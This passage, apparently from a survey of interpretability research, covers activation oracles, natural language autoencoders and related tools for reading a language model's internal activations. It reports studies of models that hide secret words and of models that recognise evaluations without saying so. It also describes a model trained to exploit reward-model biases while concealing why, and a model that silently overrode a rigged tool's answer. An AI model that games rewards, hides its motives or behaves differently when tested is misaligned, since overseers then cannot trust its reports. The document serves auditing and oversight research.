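The auditing tests may overstate how well the oracles work. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) steered a model with a concept vector for pirates. The vector was too weak for a second model to notice any change in the text, but the oracle still detected it. They cite a suggestion by Minder and colleagues, who developed the Activation Difference Lens, that narrow fine-tuning may similarly add a strong constant vector to a model's activations. If so, an oracle can detect a secret that a model was fine-tuned to keep more easily than an ordinary thought that is present only briefly.

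They tested the released oracles on reasoning by Qwen3-32B, which had no planted secret. A judge model classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". More specific answers were often wrong. While Qwen3-32B worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle wrote that the model was uncertain about the number of fish in a pond. When asked what number the model was about to output for an arithmetic problem, the oracle answered "the number 10" both when the right answer was −8369 and when it was 138.

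In their most informative test, a puzzle either gives the length and width of a swimming pool or leaves them out, and the model's reasoning contains the same neutral phrase in both versions. If the oracle reads the model's state, it should report missing information only when the dimensions are left out. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never named what was missing.

The oracles did better with multiple-choice questions. 66% of the time, they identified why the model was changing its line of reasoning, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. There were 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

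### Better training questions

Bauer and colleagues trace part of the vagueness to the LatentQA data. Its questions often concern details of an instruction, and the activations may not contain those details. A reader that must answer anyway learns to guess, and generic guesses are often right. The questions also concern the prompt's content rather than the target model's reasoning.

They replaced these questions with new ones based on the model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Switching the context prediction task from web pages to the model's own reasoning, by itself, raised the score from 0.244 to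 0.274. Combining both changes with activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435.

The answers also became more specific, and their specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. At first, the more specific oracle invented more details, or at least more that a judge could recognise as invented. The later changes raised its score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal but the improvement for users substantial. They add that in many cases, people could learn as much by reading the model's reasoning directly.

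They also object to how others have evaluated the oracles. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes/no question, so their accuracy can be close to chance even when they give "Yes" a higher probability where it is correct than where it is not. AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On a test for sycophancy (adapting answers to please the user), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

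This doesn't fully answer the critics. Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for sycophancy, so a habit of answering "No" explains their result only if they calculated those values from the written answers. A stronger objection is that the reason a model is about to change course may depend on activations at dozens of tokens, and Jakkli and colleagues injected only a few in that test. The original oracle's score on such questions rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 activations instead of one, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's score with the full text. But more activations also make it easier for the oracle to reconstruct the text and answer from that.

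*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) inserts activations from every layer of the target model into the same layer of the oracle, so nobody has to choose a source layer. The training data is also closer to practical use, with 37.5% questions about the target model's beliefs about its user, 37.5% context prediction and 25% prediction of the target model's own replies and reasoning steps.

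### Does the oracle know when it is right?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, because training never rewarded them for expressing doubt. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for reliable ways to measure an oracle's confidence. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples per method. One method asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another asked the same question 20 times and measured how often the oracle gave its most common answer. A third, forced choice, compared the probabilities the oracle gave to the 20 possible words.

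| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The AUC here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The oracle's stated confidence did not help distinguish them. On Gemma-2-9B, it wrote "100" almost every time, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was more confident on average when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was a much better guide. In their own secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, which raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

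Forced choice shows that the oracles extract more information than their free answers contain. Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. They were usually words like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle still gave the secret word the highest probability of the 20. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses forced choice to test whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers compare the oracle's scores for the two words and ask the question with the options in both orders, because the oracle may favour the option it read last. An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding has no list of options to compare, so they have to rely on agreement.

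The source layer mattered more here than in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, where the middle of the model was a good default. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle found 41% of the secret words when given activations from 75% of the way up the model, but only 6% when given those from the middle. On Gemma-2-9B, activations from 25% of the way up worked best among the three trained depths.

### Learning to ignore what is always there

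Training an oracle on the model it will read can make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested oracles on versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. For models trained only to give hints about their word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Models that refused to discuss their secret were harder for every oracle to read, and the differences between oracles were smaller on these models.

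Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern with two small models, one that preferred Italian food and one fixated on submarines. The oracle trained on each model often missed that model's trait but detected the other model's.

They explain the failure by splitting an activation for a text $x$ into parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + q(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average activation, $q(x)$ is the trace of its quirk, and $\delta(x)$ is the part specific to the text. The training questions are all about the text, so the right answers never depend on $\mu$ and the oracle learns to ignore it. If the quirk is present throughout training, the oracle learns to ignore $q(x)$ for the same reason. Bersia and Gaintseva's measurements fit this account. A simple probe could still find the secret word inside an oracle that failed to name it, and the suppression arose in the oracle's middle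 to late layers.

These results suggest that the lack of fine-tuned models in the training data helped the oracles, whereas Karvonen and colleagues had treated it as a handicap that their oracles overcame. An oracle works best when it is trained on an earlier version of the model that lacked the behaviour in question. Such a version exists if the behaviour came from a known fine-tuning step, but often doesn't exist if the behaviour emerged during pretraining.

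### Should the reader stay frozen?

The blind spots are a reason to keep the receiving model frozen, because a frozen model can't learn from training questions what to leave out. A frozen copy of the target model also processes the vector with the target's own weights, so its description is better evidence of what the target can do with that vector. An oracle may find information that the target can't use. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned facts into Llama and Qwen models, and the oracles answered yes/no questions about those facts better than the fine-tuned models did. This is useful in an audit but misleading for someone who wants to know how the target model would interpret the vector.

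Researchers can train an adapter while keeping the model frozen. Pepper and colleagues' adapter named topics about as well as a model with trained weights. The adapter's bias can also mislead, but researchers can inspect it by injecting it alone.

Trained readers answer harder questions better than untrained ones. Activation Oracles and LatentQA both scored far above the untrained methods in Zhao and colleagues' comparison on short texts. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models scored close to chance on classification, though they suspect the wording of the prompt was partly responsible. They compared their oracles with untrained models but not with a frozen model with a trained adapter, so the auditing tests don't show how much of the gain required changing the model's weights.

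Reading a vector and answering questions about it may not require the same model. Zhao and colleagues object that an oracle does both in a single step, so when an answer is wrong, nobody can tell whether the reading or the answering failed. In their method, a trained model first predicts the text that the activation came from, without seeing any question. A separate frozen model then answers from that text alone, and a person can check the text for made-up details.

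At first this scored 0.458 on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly below LatentQA's 0.475. They then generated eight versions of each text and trained the first model to prefer the better ones. Four rounds of this raised the score to 0.608, but by then 28% of the reconstructed texts consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from 0.6%. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and the final grades for the gist and details, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

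## Training a model to describe vectors by reconstructing them

LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a reader model on questions whose answers researchers already know, usually because the answer is in the text that produced the activation. Researchers don't have answers for what a model computes but doesn't write down, such as a plan for the end of a sentence or a guess about who the user is. The reader has to generalise to these cases, where its errors are hard to notice.

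Natural language autoencoders don't need labels. One model turns an activation into a text description, and a second model, which sees only that text, tries to rebuild the activation. A description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the full method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

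### From vector to text and back

The verbalizer, the model that writes the description, has the same architecture as the target model. The researchers take an activation $h$ from a middle or later layer of the target, rescale it to a fixed length, and substitute it for one token embedding in a fixed prompt to write four or five short snippets about the vector. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.

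The reconstructor also has the target's architecture, but without the layers above the one that supplied the activation. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt. The researchers take its activation at the last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned offset to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* explains that a model that has just read a description is in a different state from one partway through the original text, and that the matrix and offset map the first state to the second.

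Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right]$$

Both vectors have length one when the researchers compare them, so the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(h, \hat{h})$ and only direction counts.

To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with that of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$. They call the measure the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

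$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and both are equally common. Their mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.6)$ for the first and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the second, the error is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$ in both cases, so

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.40}{0.50} = 0.20$$

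The cosine similarity of 0.8 looks much better than the FVE of 0.20, but the mean alone already has a similarity of 0.71 to both activations. With reconstructions of $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.28, 0.96)$, the error falls to 0.08 and the FVE rises to 0.84. FVE measures how closely the reconstructed vectors match the originals, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a description is true.

### Two models, two kinds of update

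At each training step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations. The reconstructor then learns to predict the original activations from these descriptions, which is an ordinary regression problem.

The verbalizer needs a different update because its output is a series of sampled words, and the error can't pass back through the choice of a word as a gradient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, with the negative error as the reward:

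$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

Training on open models uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the first two more likely and the third less likely.

This reward doesn't require the description to be in English, or in any language. The two models could settle on strings of odd tokens that only the reconstructor understands. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had before reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

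$$\mathbb{E}[r(h, z)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the current verbalizer, $\pi_0$ the earlier one and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty only helps if $\pi_0$ already writes readable text. The researchers found little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

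### The cold start

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They attribute this to the verbalizer never having been given a middle-layer activation as a token embedding. In some early runs, the FVE rose even though the text had become garbled.

They therefore begin with supervised training on summaries. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. For example, a passage about Korean court politics breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude notes that the dynasty's name needs completing and that the story is moving on to a cabinet meeting. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the last token of the cut-off text, and the reconstructor learns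 to produce that activation from the summary.

This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. Each doubling of the number of reinforcement learning steps adds roughly the same amount to the FVE. On Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

The descriptions thus begin as another model's guesses about a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B to test how much of this guesswork survives training. It ends every summary with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 iterations. A sentence that never changes uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. Falsehoods that varied with the text lasted better. An autoencoder that started from deliberately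 false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with the usual 0.70, but almost all its claims remained implausible.

The injected vector's length also matters. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend scaling it to about the 75th percentile of activation norms at the source layer, which is much longer than a typical token embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can read it, but they haven't studied this carefully.

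To choose the scale, they trained the verbalizer once on correct summaries and once on shuffled ones, and picked the scale with the largest gap in final loss. The loss alone could fall just because the model had learned the labels' style, as with Pepper and colleagues' bias. In informal experiments, applying a learned matrix and offset before injection, much like one of Pepper and colleagues' adapters, gave a small further improvement.

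### A rhyme, a wrong guess and a rigged tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", to which the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit as a likely ending. They also contained invented details, including a request to fix a poem. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

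The method was more useful for a problem nobody understood. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This pattern led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

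In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the model detected the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

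These cases are stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because the researchers checked each one by other means. They recommend reading for themes that recur across several tokens and giving little weight to individual claims.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model had recognised a test without saying so. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each reply, and counted the model as aware of the test if a grader found awareness in any description. The grader agreed with human judgement on 97% of 186 hand-checked descriptions.

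According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary use of claude.ai. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

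A single positive description out of 50 is a low bar. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of 26% per transcript would require only about 0.6% of descriptions to be positive:

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 0.26$$

The low rate on ordinary conversations shows that the rule doesn't flag everything, but the percentages are useful only for comparison. The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own words did. Even descriptions from tokens right next to an explicit statement of suspicion showed no sign of it.

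The researchers then tried to change the model's awareness of being tested. Steering the model towards a state associated with being tested raised the measured rate of awareness, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic left the rate equal or lower in every case, though several differences were within noise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that an activation encoding only the artificial look of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would respond in the same way. The objection is plausible for SWE-bench, where the grader accepted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, because a model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without concluding that it is being tested.

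### An audit without the training data

The most demanding test was an auditing game with a misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score an AI's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 won if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

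Agents with an autoencoder won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder was trained only on generic text. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show an odd behaviour and then found descriptions, most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply, that connected the behaviour to known reward-model biases.

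The autoencoder didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. It also didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they often found the fictional study almost immediately. It did raise the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. Those agents mostly looked at data from later stages. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that a real auditor might lack. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way up the model identified individual biases but not the concept behind them.

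The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights also contained the fictional study. Some of its descriptions may draw on that memory as well as on the injected activation. This matters little to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activation contained. Each version of a model may not need its own autoencoder. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an autoencoder trained on the original model loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions.

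### Should the verbalizer see more than one layer?

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B only on activations from layer 24, but its verbalizer could also describe activations from other layers, sometimes better than those from layer 24. When the researchers steered Qwen with a concept vector at layer 12, the verbalizer named the concept more reliably from an activation at layer 12 or 18 than from one at layer 24. Early layers also worked better than layer 24 for six models that each kept a different word secret. A verbalizer that had learned a code specific to layer 24 would have done worse on every other layer, so these results are further evidence that layers share much of their coordinate system.

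Bazzani and Mossing then gave a verbalizer the activations from all 28 layers from 8 to 35, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. This version detected the early-layer concepts and secret words better, and did about as well or better on the other tests. Having the reconstructor rebuild more layers brought no benefit.

At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens, so they also tried averaging neighbouring activations to reduce the number of descriptions. Averaging dilutes anything present in only one of the activations. Secret words showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply, so they became harder to recover each time the averaging window was widened. Signs that the model had fabricated information were spread over the whole fabricated passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until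 the window grew longer than the passage.

### Writing text that activates the vector

Only a person, another model or the reconstructor can check a description. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that relies on the target model. Its maximally-activating example metamodel receives a vector and writes text intended to evoke that vector when the target model reads it. Given a vector for war, the metamodel should write a passage about war rather than a statement that the vector concerns war.

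The usual way to get such examples is to search a large collection of texts for the passages that activate a direction most strongly. The search can find only what the collection contains. The metamodel can write a better example than any in the collection, and its reward measures how well the text $x$ matches the vector $v$:

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the activation of the unmodified target model at token $t$ of the new text. If the activations at the three tokens of a text have cosine similarities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 with the vector, the text scores 0.7.

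De Schamphelaere and colleagues built one metamodel from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to describe vectors from layer 42. They insert the vector by norm-matched addition after the second layer. Like the autoencoder, the metamodel starts with supervised training, but its eight million examples need no summaries from another model. Half pair an activation with the text that produced it, and half pair an SAE direction with text that strongly activates that direction's feature. They then train the metamodel with reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of activations and SAE directions, with a small penalty for length and no KL penalty.

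For 89% of the 512 SAE features that the metamodel had not trained on, at least one of eight texts activated the feature. For about 30% of features, the best of the eight texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens.

The table compares the metamodel with a natural language autoencoder for the same model and with a search of that collection. The first row gives the similarity between the text's best-matching activation and the original, after subtracting the average activation. The next two rows show how often a judge chose the right concept from ten options after reading eight texts from each method. The last two rows show how often at least one of eight texts contained the right word.

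| Test | Metamodel | Autoencoder | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a held-out activation, one text | 0.759 | 0.567 | 0.572 |
| Concept vectors for 334 text concepts | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Learned vectors for 119 persona behaviours | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Unstated concept in a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Unstated link in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

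Corpus search gained about 0.025 in similarity each time the collection doubled. If that trend continued, matching a single text from the metamodel would take about 7.5 more doublings, or nearly two billion tokens. Although the metamodel was trained only on English web text and features from an English SAE, it beat a search of the relevant collection in 12 of 21 other domains. These domains were nine natural languages, eight programming languages and four sources of mathematics.

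The first row is weak evidence about the autoencoder. Its descriptions were written for the reconstructor, so there is no reason to expect them to put the target model into the original state. The autoencoder also had less training, since the metamodel generated about five times as many texts during reinforcement learning. On concept vectors, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, though the metamodel's texts were a quarter as long.

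The autoencoder's lead in the last two rows matters more for reading what a model has inferred but not stated. The metamodel can also name such concepts. For example, one passage described a ration book, a photograph and letters that stopped after a telegram, without mentioning war, and the metamodel's text mentioned war. But the metamodel named unstated concepts less often than the autoencoder, perhaps because many texts can evoke a similar activation without containing the one word the test requires. The autoencoder's longer descriptions also gave it more chances to include that word.

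The metamodel could also recover instructions hidden in a model's weights. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small updates that make the model write a few chosen words after a trigger such as "Norway". They gave the metamodel the direction that each update writes into the residual stream, using whichever sign worked better. When the trigger was a topic like this, 85% of the metamodel's texts contained at least one of the chosen words. It never recovered a three-digit trigger.

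### What the rewards leave out

The autoencoder is rewarded for reconstructing the whole activation, including parts that no auditor needs. For example, information about the last token of the text helps the reconstructor, but an auditor can easily look that token up. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder that was warm-started on only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token. It reached an FVE of 0.67, almost as high as when the warm start used full summaries.

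This may explain why longer training doesn't always help. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 autoencoders for 500 iterations, and every test score improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at showing how Qwen was solving a maths problem and when a book had been written, while reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers suggest that the descriptions lost details useful to an auditor and gained others that helped the reconstructor more. Scores for secret words and injected concepts, however, kept rising for most of training.

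Mentioning a trait that appears equally in every activation should earn the verbalizer no reward, because the reconstructor can store that trait in its learned offset. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles ignored constant traits for a similar reason, and switching from questions to reconstruction would not remove that problem.

Squared error can also fail to reward useful information, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's lowest expected error is the same with or without the description. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation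 and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose "right". On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

The reward also never compares a description with a false alternative. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether this matters using a reconstructor. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation to its own description over those of other activations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it matched the activation to the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons, that is about one and a half standard errors above chance. A description can therefore identify an activation even if its individual claims are unreliable.

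The metamodel's reward is harder to satisfy with a false statement, because anyone can run the target model on the text and measure the result. But the reward requires a match with the vector at only one token, and it doesn't depend on whether the texts cover the different situations in which a feature is active. Descriptions of SAE features based on the metamodel's texts matched 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages found by corpus search. A person reading the texts can also misjudge what they have in common.

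For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 texts caused any activation. These failures were much more common for features related to lists and tables than for features related to topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone sometimes doesn't determine the context in which its feature becomes active. If so, autoencoders and oracles should do poorly on the same features, but nobody has tested this yet.

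## Giving the vector to a different model

In nearly all the experiments so far, the receiving model was the source model or a fine-tuned copy of it. Researchers might prefer a different receiver because it is larger or because they have already trained it as a reader. But its vectors may have a different number of dimensions and a different typical length, and its layers may not correspond to the source model's.

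Two models can have activations of the same width but different axes, because nothing in training makes the 12th number mean the same thing in models that start from different random weights. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both use 4,096 numbers per activation, but the similarity between their activations on the same text averages only 0.1%, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The similarity between Llama-3.1-8B and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, averages 96.6%, so those two models probably share much of their training.

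### Learning a map between two models

The usual remedy is to run both models on the same texts and learn to predict one model's activations from the other's. For an affine map, $f(h) = Ah + b$, the researcher looks for the matrix $A$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_s \|A h_s^{\ell} + b - g_s^{\ell^*}\|^2$$

Here $h_s^{\ell}$ is the source model's activation for text $s$ at the source layer, and $g_s^{\ell^*}$ is the receiving model's activation for the same text at the target layer. Suppose the receiving model's axes are turned by 90 degrees and its vectors are twice as long. The right matrix then sends $(3, 1)$ to $(-2, 6)$:

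$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the models' widths differ, $A$ is rectangular. Fitting the map requires no labels, but both activations in a pair must come after exactly the same text. If the models split text differently, pairs can come only from positions where their token boundaries coincide.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted such maps on 10,000 passages from the Pile and used them to insert activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and from a smaller Pythia model into a larger one. With the token identity prompt, the output matched the original next-token prediction for up to 70% of passages with Vicuna and 80% with Pythia, depending on the pair of layers. Precision was highest when the source and target layers were at similar depths, and early layers of the larger model were the most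 effective targets.

Both patterns make sense. Two models of the same family have probably done similar processing at similar depths, so a linear map between them has less to correct. Injecting at an early layer leaves the larger model more layers to use the vector, as it does within a single model.

### Does a larger model read better?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also repeated their entity description experiment with activations from Vicuna 7B. From these activations, Vicuna 13B generally described both popular and rare entities better than Vicuna 7B did. But the larger model may know more about each entity, so its better descriptions don't show that it extracted more from the vector.

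Pythia was an exception. The 6.9-billion-parameter model described its own activations better than the 12-billion-parameter model described its own, and using the larger model as the receiver helped less. The researchers suggest that the larger Pythia may favour predicting the output over combining the words of its input.

Meng and colleagues found a similar limit with trained readers. They used adapters to carry SAE features from models of one and four billion parameters into a 27-billion-parameter model trained to describe features. On all three test sets, the large reader described the one-billion-parameter model's features better than that model's own reader did. It didn't improve the descriptions for the four-billion-parameter model, whose own reader was already better. A larger receiver seems to help most when the source model is a poor reader.

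### Is a model its own best reader?

If a model has privileged access to its own computations, it should learn to explain them more accurately than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests this by training several models to explain the same target model. For SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, each model receives a feature's vector at its input embeddings and learns to write the feature's label. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B also learn a linear projection for each source layer.

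The table gives two scores out of 100. For held-out SAE features, a judge model compared each description with the existing label. For whole activations, which were not in the training data, the score is the correlation between the vector's real activity across a text and the activity predicted from the description.

| Model writing the description | Similarity to target's activations | SAE features | Whole activations |
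|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection fitted beforehand | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection starting at random | Not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five scales | Same model | 40.1 | 43.3 |

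For features, these results seem better explained by how closely the models' vector spaces match than by a model's privileged access to itself. Llama-3-8B explains the target as well as the target explains itself, though it is a different model. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 33.8 on whole activations when its projection was fitted on paired activations before training, and 12.6 when it wasn't, though the model started from the same weights both times. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, Gemma-2-9B itself 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B 34.5.

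On whole activations, the untrained Llama beat both Qwen and the larger Llama, even though those two had trained on labelled features. A projection learned from SAE features may translate those directions well but distort other parts of an activation, whereas a model reading its own vectors needs no translation.

Matched spaces also reduce the training data needed. With 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the training set), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on SAE features, while Qwen, which had to learn to translate between the spaces as well as do the task, reached 35% of its own.

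### When the vector isn't needed

The same researchers trained models to predict the result of activation patching. The explaining model is given a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and a vector from the corresponding sentence about Rome. It predicts whether inserting the vector at a given position would change the target's answer and, if so, to what. They also trained each target to make these predictions about itself without the vector. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly correct.

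| Target | Explained by itself | By itself, without the vector | By the other model, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better without the vector than the other model did with it. So at least half of each model's advantage can't depend on reading the vector.

Another task involved no injection. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question and trained a model to predict how the target's answer would change without the hint. Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Differences between the models' vector spaces can't explain these gaps, but a model that starts as a copy of the target can often predict the target's answer by working out its own answer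 to the question without the hint.

This advantage is real, but it comes from sharing the target's weights and doesn't show that the model inspects its own internal states. Training Llama-3-8B on the patching task would test how much of the advantage a closely related model has, but the researchers compared only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B on that task.

### One reader for many models

If the main obstacle is translation, one trained reader should work for many models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses Qwen3-4B to read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. For each source model and layer, an adapter turns a single activation into a sequence of input vectors for Qwen. The adapter first learns to make a frozen Qwen reproduce the text that produced the activation. Then the adapter and a small update to Qwen's weights are trained so that Qwen can answer questions about the text.

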